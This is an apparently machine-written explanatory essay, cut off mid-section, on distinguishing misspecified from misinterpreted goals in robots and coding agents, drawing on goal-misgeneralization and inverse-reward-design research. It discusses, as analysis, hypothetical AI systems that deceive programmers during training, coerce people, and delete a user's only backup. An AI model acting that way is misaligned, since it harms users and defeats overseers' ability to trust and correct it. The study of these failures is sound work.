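# Telling a misspecified goal from a misinterpreted one in AI systems that take goals as input

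## How a goal reaches a system, and where it can go wrong

A goal-conditioned system is an AI system whose behavior depends on both what it observes and a goal that someone gives it at run time. A chess program has a single goal, winning, which its programmers set in advance, whereas a household robot or a coding assistant gets a new goal with every request. When a goal-conditioned system does the wrong thing, two obvious possible causes are that the person supplied the wrong goal or that the system misinterpreted it. The right fix depends on the cause, since retraining a robot does little if the person keeps asking for the wrong thing, and a clearer instruction does little if the robot misreads clear instructions.

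One common kind of goal-conditioned system is a robot arm whose controller, called a policy, turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the milk in the basket" into motor commands. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four such policies in simulation and two of them also on real robots.

Other robots work from a goal image, a picture of the scene as it should look when the job is done. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that needs only one such picture. The system is built around a world model, a network that predicts how a given movement of the robot will change the scene. A search procedure tries many sequences of movements in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the picture. An earlier system, *V-JEPA 2* (2025), used three pictures in a row to pick up an object and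 put it somewhere, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place.

Software agents take their goals in prose. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design: a language model proposes a command or a file edit, a surrounding program (the harness) runs it and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the turn is complete. The goal might be to delete a stale branch of a code repository, meaning a line of work that nobody is pursuing any more. A person in a hurry may call it just "the old one".

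### From goal to action

The standard notation for such a policy is π(a | s, g), the probability of taking action a when the system observes state s and has goal g. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, split it into parts:

π(a | s, g) = h(I(s, φ(g)))

Here φ is the goal encoder, the only part that takes the goal itself as input. It turns the goal into a list of numbers, which the function I combines with the observation. The action head, h, then produces the action.

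Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained an early robot to work from goal images. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, they point out that comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, because two similar arrangements of objects can have very different pixels. Their encoder e therefore compresses the goal image g into a short code, z_g = e(g), and the policy receives only the code. RoboJEPA works similarly. It searches for the actions that minimize ‖ẑ − z_g‖₁, where ẑ is the code that the world model predicts for the final scene and z_g is the code of the goal image. If an encoder gave the same code to a picture of a red block in a bowl and a picture of a blue block in a bowl, no later part of the system could recover the difference.

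This is why *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) requires a code to keep enough information for the best possible policy. An encoding that meets this requirement can otherwise be poor without doing much harm. Sakib and colleagues took exact codes for goals in a simulated maze and added noise until the codes carried essentially no information about which distant goals were farther away. Success fell by only 6.4 percentage points with one learning algorithm and 5.1 with another, likely because they drew the noise once and kept it fixed, so each goal still had its own code.

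The encoder is not always a separate component. In a software agent, the same language model reads the task and proposes the commands. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes robot policies in which a large perception module takes in the instruction and, in most designs, a smaller action module takes it in again. It is safer to speak of the "reader", meaning whatever in the system turns the supplied goal into a target, which may include most of the network.

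### Four ways to end up with the red block

Between what a person wants and what a system does lie two further steps:

intention → supplied goal → reading → action

The intention is what the human wanted to happen, as far as they had decided. The supplied goal is the sentence, picture or target state the human gave the system. The reading is the target the system derived from that goal. Errors can occur between intention and supplied goal, between supplied goal and reading, and between reading and action, where the system may pursue the right target but fail to reach it.

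A robot faces a red block and a blue block. The human wants the blue one, but the robot takes the red one.

Perhaps the human said "pick up the block", which could mean either block, or said "pick up the red block" by a slip of the tongue. Either way, the human gave a misspecified goal, meaning a supplied goal that does not convey the intention to a competent reader (roughly, one who knows the language and the situation) with the context available. "Pick up the block" is also an underspecified goal, since it leaves several readings open, whereas "pick up the red block" clearly identifies the wrong block. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) points out that a request may be underspecified in one setting and well specified in another. If the human had just told the robot to leave everything red alone, "pick up the block" would have been enough to convey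 the intention.

A goal is misinterpreted when it would have conveyed the human's intention to a competent reader, but the system read it differently. For example, a human says "pick up the blue block" and the system concludes that its target is the red block.

The system may instead have registered the blue block as the target and gone for the red one anyway. In that case, it read the goal but did not follow it. Jiang and colleagues could recover the requested object from the internal states of policies that mostly reached for another. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, where they warn that stating a goal is not enough if the agent has "misunderstood or ignored" it.

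Finally, a system may be unable to carry out the goal. The robot aims for the blue block but misses and grips the red one. Zhang and colleagues deliberately caused aiming errors by adding a small constant offset to every motion command. One policy's success rate on simulated tabletop tasks fell from 0.96 to 0.09, even though nothing was wrong with the instruction.

| Failure | What the human said | Target the system derived | How the robot came to take the red block |
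|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified goal | "Pick up the block" or "Pick up the red block" | Red block | It went where the reading pointed |
| Misinterpreted goal | "Pick up the blue block" | Red block | It went where the reading pointed |
| Goal read but not followed | "Pick up the blue block" | Blue block | It went for the red block anyway |
| Inability | "Pick up the blue block" | Blue block | It reached for the blue block and missed |

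A goal image can specify the wrong block as easily as a sentence can. Developers can't photograph a scene that doesn't exist yet, so they often have an image editor produce the goal image from a photo of the current scene and a written instruction. Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, found that strong general-purpose editors sometimes fail to follow the instruction, make changes that nobody requested or invent objects. They compared editors by how often a robot succeeded with their images. Success correlated with whether the images showed the right object in the right final state (a rank correlation of about 0.9) but was unrelated to photorealism.

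In this arrangement, whether a goal was misspecified or misinterpreted also depends on what counts as part of the system. If the human types "put the blue block in the bowl" and the editor draws the red block in the bowl, the robot policy receives only the wrong picture. The goal is misspecified if the system is the policy alone, but the human's sentence was misinterpreted if the system includes the editor. Both descriptions are right, so anyone assigning the fault has to choose the system's boundary first.

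Studies of actual failures find faults at several points in the chain. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) classifies 133 cases in which one of two robot policies failed on an instruction. About half were misunderstandings of the task. For example, a policy asked for "the middle bowl" took the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the one in the middle of the row on the table. In just under a quarter, the policy picked the wrong object even though the instruction named the right one directly. In about another quarter, it reached the right target but got the movement wrong. The rest were multi-step plans that the policy abandoned halfway. A single annotator assigned all the labels, so the exact shares deserve some caution. *NarrativeFlow* (2026) similarly classifies 100 failures of a robot model. Thirty were errors in understanding the instruction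 and the scene together, and 36 were errors of motion. Nine involved ambiguous instructions, and another 13 involved mistakes by the person who wrote the instruction for the dataset.

The largest count for software agents comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which drew 16,118 episodes of developers objecting to an agent's work from 20,574 real sessions. In one episode, a developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages to click through, and got a page that scrolls forever. Tang and colleagues attributed 15% of episodes to an underspecified instruction and 36% to a failure to follow a clear one, which includes both misreading the instruction and not following it. They could not tell the cause from the log in another 27%. The other labels are also unreliable, since two human experts agreed on the cause only 65% of the time.

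Machine learning has a similar, older distinction between a wrong reward and a wrong goal learned from a right reward. In training, a designer writes a reward, a score that the system learns to maximize. If the reward is wrong, the system learns to pursue the wrong thing. But Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a right reward can also produce a wrong goal. They trained an agent on a video game, CoinRun, with a reward for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish such cases from flawed specification and add that the system must be capable of the intended task, which excludes failures caused by inability. A wrong reward corresponds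 to a misspecified goal. Goal misgeneralization corresponds to both misinterpreting a goal and not following it, and does not separate them, because Shah and colleagues define it by behavior and do not require that the system represent any goal internally. The main difference is that a designer writes the reward before the system goes into use, so the question of which side failed is about training, whereas a supplied goal is an input, so the question comes up again each time someone uses the system.

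### One correction for three faults

In everyday use, people mostly respond to a wrong action by correcting it. Röder and Eppe (2022), in *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections*, trained a simulated robot to take such corrections mid-task. Two or three objects lie on a table, and a program acting as the instructor tells the robot what to do. If the robot interacts with the wrong object, the program adds a correction to the original instruction, and the robot continues with the combined text as its goal. Half of the training episodes included a correction. The robot learned to handle them, though pushing tasks with three objects took millions of simulation steps.

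Röder and Eppe distinguish three sources of misunderstanding and play all of them out in one scene with a red and a blue cuboid, where the instructor wants the blue one:

- The instruction is ambiguous. The instructor says "reach the cuboid", the robot goes to the red one, and the correction is "sorry, the blue cuboid".
- The robot does not know a word. The instructor says "reach the azure cuboid", the robot guesses red, and the correction is "actually, the blue cuboid".
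- The instruction does not match what the speaker meant. The instructor says "reach the red cuboid", the robot does so, and the correction is "actually, the blue".

The ambiguous instruction is an underspecified goal, and the slip is a misspecified goal that points to the wrong target. The azure case is a misinterpreted goal, since a competent reader looking at one red and one blue cuboid would know which was meant. The same correction works in all three cases because it names the target in words the robot knows, regardless of what went wrong earlier. An onlooker who hears "sorry, the blue cuboid" and sees the robot switch therefore learns which cuboid the speaker wanted, but not why the robot went to the red one. The word "sorry" doesn't reveal the cause either, because Röder and Eppe's examples use it both for ambiguous instructions and for slips.

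The switch does not even show that the robot understood the correction. Röder and Eppe acknowledge that with two objects on the table, learning to take corrections basically amounts to learning to go to the other object. A robot that didn't understand the word "blue" could do that.

Zhang and colleagues got the same kind of repair from a newer system, in which a language model with vision monitors the robot, compares its behavior with the user's request and rewrites the instruction where necessary. If the robot has already started on the wrong task, it first retraces its movements. The success rate rose from 0.51 to 0.73 with unusually worded requests, from zero to 0.96 when a simulated mishearing had given the robot the wrong task, and from 0.07 to 0.91 when the user switched tasks after the robot had started. In the last case, the original goal conveyed the user's intention correctly and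 the intention then changed, so a successful correction doesn't show that either the human or the robot made a mistake.

A clearer instruction may not help if the robot is unable to do the task. Adding "push right, slightly" to a robot's instruction did not help against offsets in its motion commands, and in one test with random offsets it cut the success rate from 0.42 to 0.16. Zhang and colleagues had to train a separate input for advice about movement. So if a robot fetches the blue block after being told "the blue one", inability was probably not the problem the first time. The other three histories in the table remain possible, including the one in which the robot had registered "blue" from the start, because a second mention may have been enough to change its choice.

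## Deciding what the correct reading was

Whether a goal was misspecified or misinterpreted depends on what a competent reader would have understood by it. Until an investigator settles that, nobody can tell whether the robot that took the red block misread its instruction or followed a bad one.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* defines a request to a software agent as underspecified when its words and the available context together do not determine a single course of action. Ambiguity, by contrast, is a property of the words alone.

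The paper turns this definition into a check that a separate program runs before the agent acts. An action has support if the chosen tool serves some part of the request and the values the agent fills in follow from the context. The values don't have to appear word for word. For example, a payment of $1,700 has support if the user mentioned owing two months' rent at $850 a month. The action passes only if no different action has the same support. When a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request, paying and declining both have support, so the agent should ask. The check doesn't use the user's actual intention, so an agent that pays fails it even if the user wanted the agent to pay.

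People can apply the definition consistently, at least to short cases. Two of the paper's authors independently judged 188 agent runs, averaging about two steps each, and disagreed on only eight. In Tang and colleagues' study, the experts worked from logs of real coding sessions and agreed far less often on the cause of a failure.

But a different standard can give a different answer for the same run. The paper also tried the check on 326 runs in which the agent had done what a benchmark's answer key expected, and the check stopped 13% of them. The paper doesn't count these as false alarms, because a run can match the key even when the request left other readings open.

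The definition also does not fully specify what counts as context. The paper includes the request, the agent's tool documentation and the record of earlier actions, and allows for additions such as long-term memory. It leaves open how much common sense counts, and people who disagree about that will disagree about who was at fault.

### Literal words, reasonable readers and evidence

Under the literal standard, a system has read a goal correctly if the words permit what it does. The human is responsible for anything the words leave out. This standard is attractive because the human can check a goal in advance by rereading it, without having to predict what the system will infer.

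Inference can also go badly wrong. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that carries out every order with one that estimates the human's preferences from the orders and then does whatever scores best on that estimate. They find that the second robot can do worse than the first if its model lacks features that matter to the human. Suppose the second robot scores its options on two features, and three options score −1, 0 and 1 on both. No weighting of the features makes the middle option the single best one, so if the human orders it because of something else they care about, the robot will not comply.

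Words seldom have a complete literal meaning, which is a problem for the literal standard. "Old", for example, has no cut-off date. A goal image is worse, since taking it literally would mean reproducing every shadow in the picture. In practice, the system can choose any reading the words allow, and the human is held responsible for the choice.

Under the reasonable-reader standard, the supplied goal includes whatever an ordinary competent listener would take for granted. People rely on the same kind of inference in conversation, an idea that *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) traces to the philosopher Paul Grice. Listeners expect a speaker to be truthful, relevant and clear and to give as much information as they need, and they use those expectations to infer things the speaker never said. For example,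 someone who hears that some of the apples are red will normally conclude that some are not. Spelling out every such inference would make requests impractically long.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for model behavior, comes close to this standard. It tells models to follow the "letter and spirit" of instructions from whoever has the higher authority. OpenAI also expects agents to fill in the details of underspecified instructions themselves while controlling side effects. A user who relies on a model's common sense is therefore relying on behavior that OpenAI has told them to expect.

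Reasonable readers can still differ. Abbaschian notes that the meaning most familiar to a listener may not be the speaker's, even though neither has reasoned carelessly. In one of his invented cases, a head of state asks an AI assistant to prepare a letter to a defence ministry and doesn't say whether it should start preparations or order action. The distinction is obvious to the speaker, but the assistant picks the more consequential reading. Whether a competent assistant would have sent such a letter without asking seems to me to matter more than which reading is more natural.

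The evidence standard goes further and treats the supplied goal as evidence of what the human wants, not as a definition of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea for rewards that designers write before a system is deployed. In its example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward puts no meaningful value on it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava.

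Their robot instead considers which aims would have led Alice to write this reward, given the terrain she had in mind:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*ᵀφ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the reward Alice wrote, w\* is the reward she meant and M̃ is the environment she was designing for. The features φ(ξ) describe a route ξ, for example how much of it crosses grass. E[...] is how well the robot would do under w\* if it followed w̃ in M̃, and β expresses how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible w\* given w̃. Since M̃ contains no lava, a w\* that penalizes lava explains w̃ just as well as one that ignores it. The robot can't tell which Alice meant, so it plans for the worst of the plausible rewards and goes around the lava.

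In simulation, this worked reliably when the robot had simple labels for each type of terrain, and less well when it first had to classify the terrain from noisy data. The same caution would keep the robot away from good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold.

Assistance games extend the approach to interaction with a human. They model a human and a machine that share an objective only the human knows at the start. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot helps a human build a shape out of blocks and revises its probabilities for the possible shapes after each block the human places. *AssistanceZero* (2025) put an assistant into the video game Minecraft, where it helped a human build a structure without knowing the plan. Evaluators rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human.

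*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that takes requests in ordinary language, lists the user's possible intentions, and judges how well each fits the conversation. It then estimates the value of asking a question and the value of acting immediately, subtracts the burden each would place on the user, and asks only if the result is higher for asking. On household planning tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

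There is a strong theoretical case for the evidence standard. Milli and colleagues proved, for a simplified series of independent decisions, that a robot with a correct model of the human does at least as well on average by acting on its best estimate of what the human wants as by obeying. It does better whenever the human is not perfectly rational. Under this standard, most failures count as failures of inference, including many that would count as the human's mistake under the literal standard. Some goals are still misspecified. For example, if a person says "the red block" by a slip and nothing in the scene suggests otherwise, a system that makes the best possible inference will still choose the red block.

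The drawback is that a verdict now depends on a model of the user. An investigator has to estimate how probable each intention was before considering the user's words, and how likely a person with that intention was to choose them. Two investigators with different assumptions could reach different verdicts from the same log. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that reliable figures for either probability may not exist, and they have a language model propose and score the candidate intentions instead.

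### The old files and the only backup

A user tells a software agent to "delete the old files" in a project folder. The agent deletes everything that nobody has touched for a year, including an archive with the project's only backup.

By the literal standard the user made the mistake. The archive was old, and the instruction covered old files.

A reasonable reader knows that people who tidy a folder want to remove what they no longer need, and that hardly anyone wants to delete their only backup. If the agent could tell that the archive was the only backup, say from its name and the lack of any other copy, it misinterpreted the goal. If nothing the agent could check showed this, the goal was misspecified, because a reasonable reader would probably have deleted the archive too.

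Under the evidence standard, it also matters what the user was thinking about. If they had forgotten the archive, they would have used the same words whether or not they wanted to keep it, so the words are weak evidence of what they wanted, much as Alice's reward is weak evidence about lava. The agent also has to consider the stakes. Suppose it is 95% sure that the archive can go, and that losing a needed backup would be 1,000 times as bad for the user as having to answer a question. The expected harm of deleting the archive is then 50 times the harm of asking, so the agent should ask. If the files only go to a recycle bin, acting first may be fine. With Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant, asking a question likewise often added nothing when users could easily correct the assistant afterwards.

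| Standard | The agent could see that the archive was the only backup | Nothing within its reach showed this |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Misspecified goal | Misspecified goal |
| Reasonable reader | Misinterpreted goal | Misspecified goal |
| Evidence | Failure of inference | Failure to ask, if the risk justified a question; otherwise misspecified goal |

The best of these standards is the one that matches what the human had reason to expect. Someone who types a deletion command at a command line has chosen a tool that executes commands literally, so they have no reason to expect it to use common sense. For an assistant that takes requests in ordinary language, the reasonable-reader standard is a sensible default. The evidence standard makes most sense for a system that can easily ask questions and could do lasting damage by not asking.

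### Shah's case against sorting failures

Alignment researchers use "outer" misalignment for a failure that comes from a wrong reward, and "inner" misalignment for one in which a system learns a wrong goal from a right reward. *Outer vs inner misalignment* classifies competent but undesirable behavior in a new environment by scoring it with the original reward. The failure is outer if the score is high and inner if it is low.

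Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, argued in January 2023 that sorting failures this way is confused. Shah had quizzed more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In one scenario, developers train an AI system to write pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) and reward it when human programmers accept them. The programmers judge every proposal correctly during training. Once deployed, the system builds farms where it forces humans to spend all day accepting useless changes. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment.

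The other scenario added only that the system had noticed it was in training and had written useful code to trick the programmers, while already planning the farms. Almost everyone called this inner misalignment. But extra information can't turn a clear outer failure into a clear inner one, so if the fuller scenario is clearly inner, the shorter one must be inner or ambiguous.

The quiz was small and informal, and people changed their minds quickly once they discussed it. They may also have assumed that the shorter story contained every relevant fact, although Shah doubted this was the explanation. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on the quiz. Comparing a system's behavior with its reward requires knowing what reward the programmers would have given in a situation that never came up in training, and there may be several defensible answers. Looking only at the feedback they gave avoids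 this problem but requires a definition of good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding good code, both scenarios are inner failures. If it means rewarding good code written for the right reasons, the fuller scenario is an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded deception. Looking for the root cause doesn't help much either, since there may be more than one.

Shah accepted that some cases, such as CoinRun, are clear, but concluded that the two terms are more useful for structuring a plan to build a safe system than for classifying what went wrong.

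One critic replied that people often do know what the reward would have been, because they can run the reward function or ask the people who gave the feedback. The same critic then strengthened Shah's point by adding that a reward nobody ever gave had no effect on the trained system, so it makes little sense to classify a failure by it. Another critic defended the labels for training that scores only outward behavior, where one can check whether the system was ever rewarded for doing something its programmers didn't want. Neither scenario included such a reward, so both are inner failures. Shah agreed that this definition is workable but expected most real cases to be a mixture, with no obvious number of bad rewards at which an inner failure becomes an outer one.

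*Outer vs inner misalignment* had already suggested treating the distinction as a matter of degree, based on how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehavior. The failure is outer if correcting a few rewards would prevent it, and inner if the system tends so strongly toward the misbehavior that hardly any change would help. Shah thought looking for causes in this way was an improvement but hard to make precise.

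Another proposal is for developers to decide in advance what each part of the system is responsible for. Suppose they reward a question-answering system for correct answers, and it kidnaps people and makes them ask easy questions. The reward seems right for the narrow task, but a penalty for kidnapping would have prevented the disaster. Whether the reward was wrong depends on whether the developers had decided that it should cover kidnapping or that the training process should produce a system that wouldn't consider it.

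### How much of the argument applies at run time

Much of Shah's difficulty comes from rewards that were never given, in situations nobody foresaw. That part mostly disappears when the goal is supplied at run time. If a user typed "delete the old files" about a particular folder, the log contains those words, and an investigator can show the same words and folder to other people and ask how they interpret the instruction.

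An investigator still has to choose a definition. The question "what would a competent reader have understood?" plays the same role as "what is good feedback?", and the answer depends on which of the three standards is used. So the proposal to divide responsibilities in advance also applies well here. Before looking at what went wrong, an investigator should write down where the system's boundary lies, what context it had access to, which standard applies and whether it could have asked for clarification.

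Verdicts will still change as more details emerge. The agent that deleted the backup looks blameless until someone notices that the archive was named "only copy, do not delete". This is reasonable as long as the earlier verdict was provisional. The researchers in Shah's quiz went wrong by giving a definite answer to a story that left the decisive fact open.

Calling a goal misinterpreted places the fault in the component that read it, such as a goal encoder or language model, but doesn't explain what caused the fault. That component was itself trained, so the same argument arises over whether its misreading came from bad training data or from poor generalization.

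### When the human had not decided

Both labels assume that the designer had an intention to convey. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Which choice is a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about color or shape, and neither is a mistake if the designer had never considered the question.

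The same happens with everyday requests. Someone asks an assistant to cut a report to ten pages without any view about which parts should go. The assistant drops the appendix, and the person sees the result and decides to keep the appendix after all. Because they formed that intention only after seeing the result, their goal wasn't misspecified and the assistant didn't misinterpret it.

Forgetting is different from not having decided. The user who forgot about the backup already wanted to keep their work, and would have said so at once if the agent had asked. Alice would likewise have ruled out lava. A useful test is whether the person could have answered straight away before seeing the result, or would have had to make up their mind. The test is hard to apply after the fact, because people who dislike an outcome may sincerely believe they had always wanted something else.

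Assistance games have trouble with such cases because they assume that the human knows the objective from the start. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give their simulated user an intention before the conversation begins, and the assistant asks questions to uncover it. Asking someone who hasn't decided may instead lead them to decide, and the wording of the question may affect what they choose. An assistant can still behave badly here, for example by making an irreversible choice without mentioning it, but it has then misused its freedom rather than misread the goal.

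### When the input cannot express the goal

Sometimes a person has a clear intention that the goal format can't express. A goal image can show how the scene should end up, but not that the robot should keep the cup upright on the way or that any of the three bowls will do. A person who wants one of those things can only choose the least misleading picture. The resulting goal is misspecified by definition because it fails to convey the intention, but the person isn't to blame, since no better picture exists. The robot didn't misread the goal either, and the problem came from the designer's choice of a format too narrow for the job.

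In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied agents in a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice among them was often inexplicable. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment act as an unofficial goal input, determining which goal the agent pursues even though nobody meant them as instructions.

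Larger experiments have since partly explained such choices. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* covers more than 100 training sequences and tests the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Conspicuous features strongly influenced what the agents pursued, and goals from early in training could persist and shape later ones. So if an input leaves part of the goal open, the agent may fill the gap with habits from its training that the user can't know about.

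The reader can have the same limitation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work if no reward the robot can consider is close to the true one. For instance, a robot that knows terrain only by its red, green and blue values may be unable to represent "avoid lava" with the simple rewards they used. More evidence from the human won't fix that. Milli and colleagues found that a robot with extra, irrelevant features in its model still did better than a blindly obedient one, whereas missing features could make it do worse. A designer who is unsure what users will care about should therefore lean toward including too many features.

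To tell this case from ordinary misspecification, an investigator can check whether the system accepts any other input that would have conveyed the intention to a competent reader. If it does, such as a different picture or a longer sentence, the person could have supplied a better goal. If it doesn't, the fault lies with the design of the input.

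## Why behavior alone often cannot settle it

Often the investigator has no record of what the person supplied, and knows only what the person wanted and what the system did. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Suppose a traveler wanted to fly on Tuesday, but the agent booked a ticket for Thursday. The ticket would look the same whether the traveler typed the wrong day or the agent misread the right one.

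A system's behavior depends on both the goal a human gives it and how it interprets that goal. Many different combinations of the two can produce the same behavior, so an observer who sees only the behavior often cannot tell which one went wrong.

### Two errors, one failure rate

Take the robot with the red block and the blue block again, and assume that it always picks up whichever block it has derived as its target. The human names the wrong block with probability m. The reader swaps the two blocks with probability r, whatever the human said. The robot takes the wrong block when exactly one of these errors occurs:

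P(wrong block) = m(1 − r) + (1 − m)r

If the human errs 10% of the time (m = 0.10) and the reader errs 2% of the time (r = 0.02), the failure rate is 0.098 + 0.018 = 0.116, or 11.6%. If the two error rates are swapped, the failure rate is still 11.6%. Watching more runs gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate but can't show which case is real.

The two cases call for different fixes. In the first, flawless instructions would cut the failure rate to 2%, while flawless interpretation would cut it only to 10%. In the second, these two figures are reversed. When the robot takes the wrong block, the probability that the human named the wrong one is about 84% (0.098/0.116) in the first case and about 16% (0.018/0.116) in the second.

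There are many more candidates than these two. The formula can also take the form

(1 − 2m)(1 − 2r) = 1 − 2 · P(wrong block)

so a failure rate of 11.6% fixes only the product on the left, at 0.768. A perfect reader and a human who errs 11.6% of the time would fit. So would a reader who errs 5% of the time and a human who errs 7.3% of the time. The oddest solution is a human who names the wrong block 90% of the time and a reader who swaps the blocks 98% of the time. Both are nearly always wrong, their errors nearly always cancel, and the robot still fails in 11.6% of runs. Common sense rules this pair out, but the failure rate doesn't.

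Errors cancel in the ordinary cases too. With error rates of 10% and 2%, both errors occur in 0.2% of runs, and the robot picks up the block the human wanted. The observer counts a success, although each side made a mistake. (With ten blocks on the table, a second error would usually lead to a third block instead, so this would happen less often.)

Splitting the record by target doesn't help much. If the error rates depend on which block the human wants, the observer can measure two failure rates instead of one, but must now infer four unknown error rates from them.

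Comparing users is more promising. If the reader errs equally often with everyone, and less than half the time, its error rate r can't be higher than the lowest failure rate any user gets. So if the same robot fails only 1% of the time for a second user, r is at most 1%, and the first user must be naming the wrong block in at least 10.8% of runs. The weak point is the assumption that the reader errs equally often with everyone. A robot that doesn't know the word "azure" will fail more often for a user who says it where everyone else says "blue".

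### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

A more general version of this problem comes up in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies an observer who doesn't know how rational the agent is.

The model of a human has two parts. The reward R scores every action in every situation by how much the human wants it. The planner p turns a reward into a policy π, a rule that gives the human's action in each situation, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the human's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer knows π perfectly and tries to recover p and R.

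The first result is that a policy can't be split uniquely into a planner and a reward. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One example is the planner that ignores its input and always outputs that policy. So the policy alone doesn't rule out any reward. An observer who picks a compatible reward and acts on it can't rule out a loss half as large as the worst possible one.

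Watching the agent in more environments doesn't solve this, though it does help if the agent is perfectly rational. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) showed that an experimenter who can freely choose the environments needs only a small number of them to recover an optimal agent's reward, apart from its units and an added constant. Neither affects the agent's choices. An agent that values four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4 makes the same choices as one that values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. But more environments wouldn't help Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who already knows what the human would do in every situation and still can't tell a strange aim from a strange way of pursuing an ordinary one.

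The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. They then give three "degenerate" pairs that are about as simple as any pair that fits the behavior:

- The human wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π regardless.
- The human wants only to follow π. The reward is 1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for any other, and the planner takes whichever action scores highest right now.
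- The human dislikes following π. The reward is −1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other, and the planner takes whichever action scores lowest.

Each of these degenerate pairs needs a program for π and a few short instructions. Any other pair that fits also contains a program for π, because applying its planner to its reward produces π. So no pair can be much shorter than the degenerate ones. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule them out.

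A fourth construction, which I think is the most troubling, reverses the sign of every reward in the true pair and uses a planner that reverses the signs back before it plans. The human it describes wants the exact opposite of what the real one wants and is systematically wrong about how to get it. This pair produces the same behavior as the true one, and its program is about as long.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show that the same action can fit opposite goals. Alice holds a full house and loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, though he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win big and judge from his confidence that he will.

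The contested step in the argument about simplicity is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the split most people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify human biases in great detail. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers change what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A critic objected that a complex description of human aims and biases could still be the shortest way to generate human behavior. The degenerate pairs have to generate the same behavior, so in that case they would be no simpler. The critic added that the same reasoning would count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics, since one can always write every event into the initial conditions.

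This seems like a fair objection to the conjecture, but it is much weaker against the reversed pair, which differs from the true one by a few instructions. Even if the true pair is slightly shorter in one programming language, that is weak evidence for whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

### From preferences to readings

The theorem is about inferring preferences from a policy. It applies to supplied goals only by analogy, with the supplied goal in place of the reward and the reader in place of the planner.

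The degenerate pairs do have counterparts, though. A planner that ignores the reward is like a robot that goes for the same block whatever it is asked for, which can succeed often if people usually want that block. The reversed pair is like the human who names the wrong block 90% of the time and the reader who swaps nearly every request.

The analogy is imperfect in a way that helps the investigator. Unlike a person's reward function, which nobody can look up, the goal supplied to an AI system is often recorded in a log file.

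Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People judge each other's aims all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply these "normative assumptions", so someone has to build them in. Similarly, when a system takes goals as input, an investigator has to decide what counts as the correct reading of a goal, because the record of failures doesn't contain that standard.

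### What an assumption about the reader buys

If the observer is willing to assume a planner, a good deal becomes recoverable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much for the most common assumptions. One of these is that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

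π(a | s) ∝ exp(β · A(s, a))

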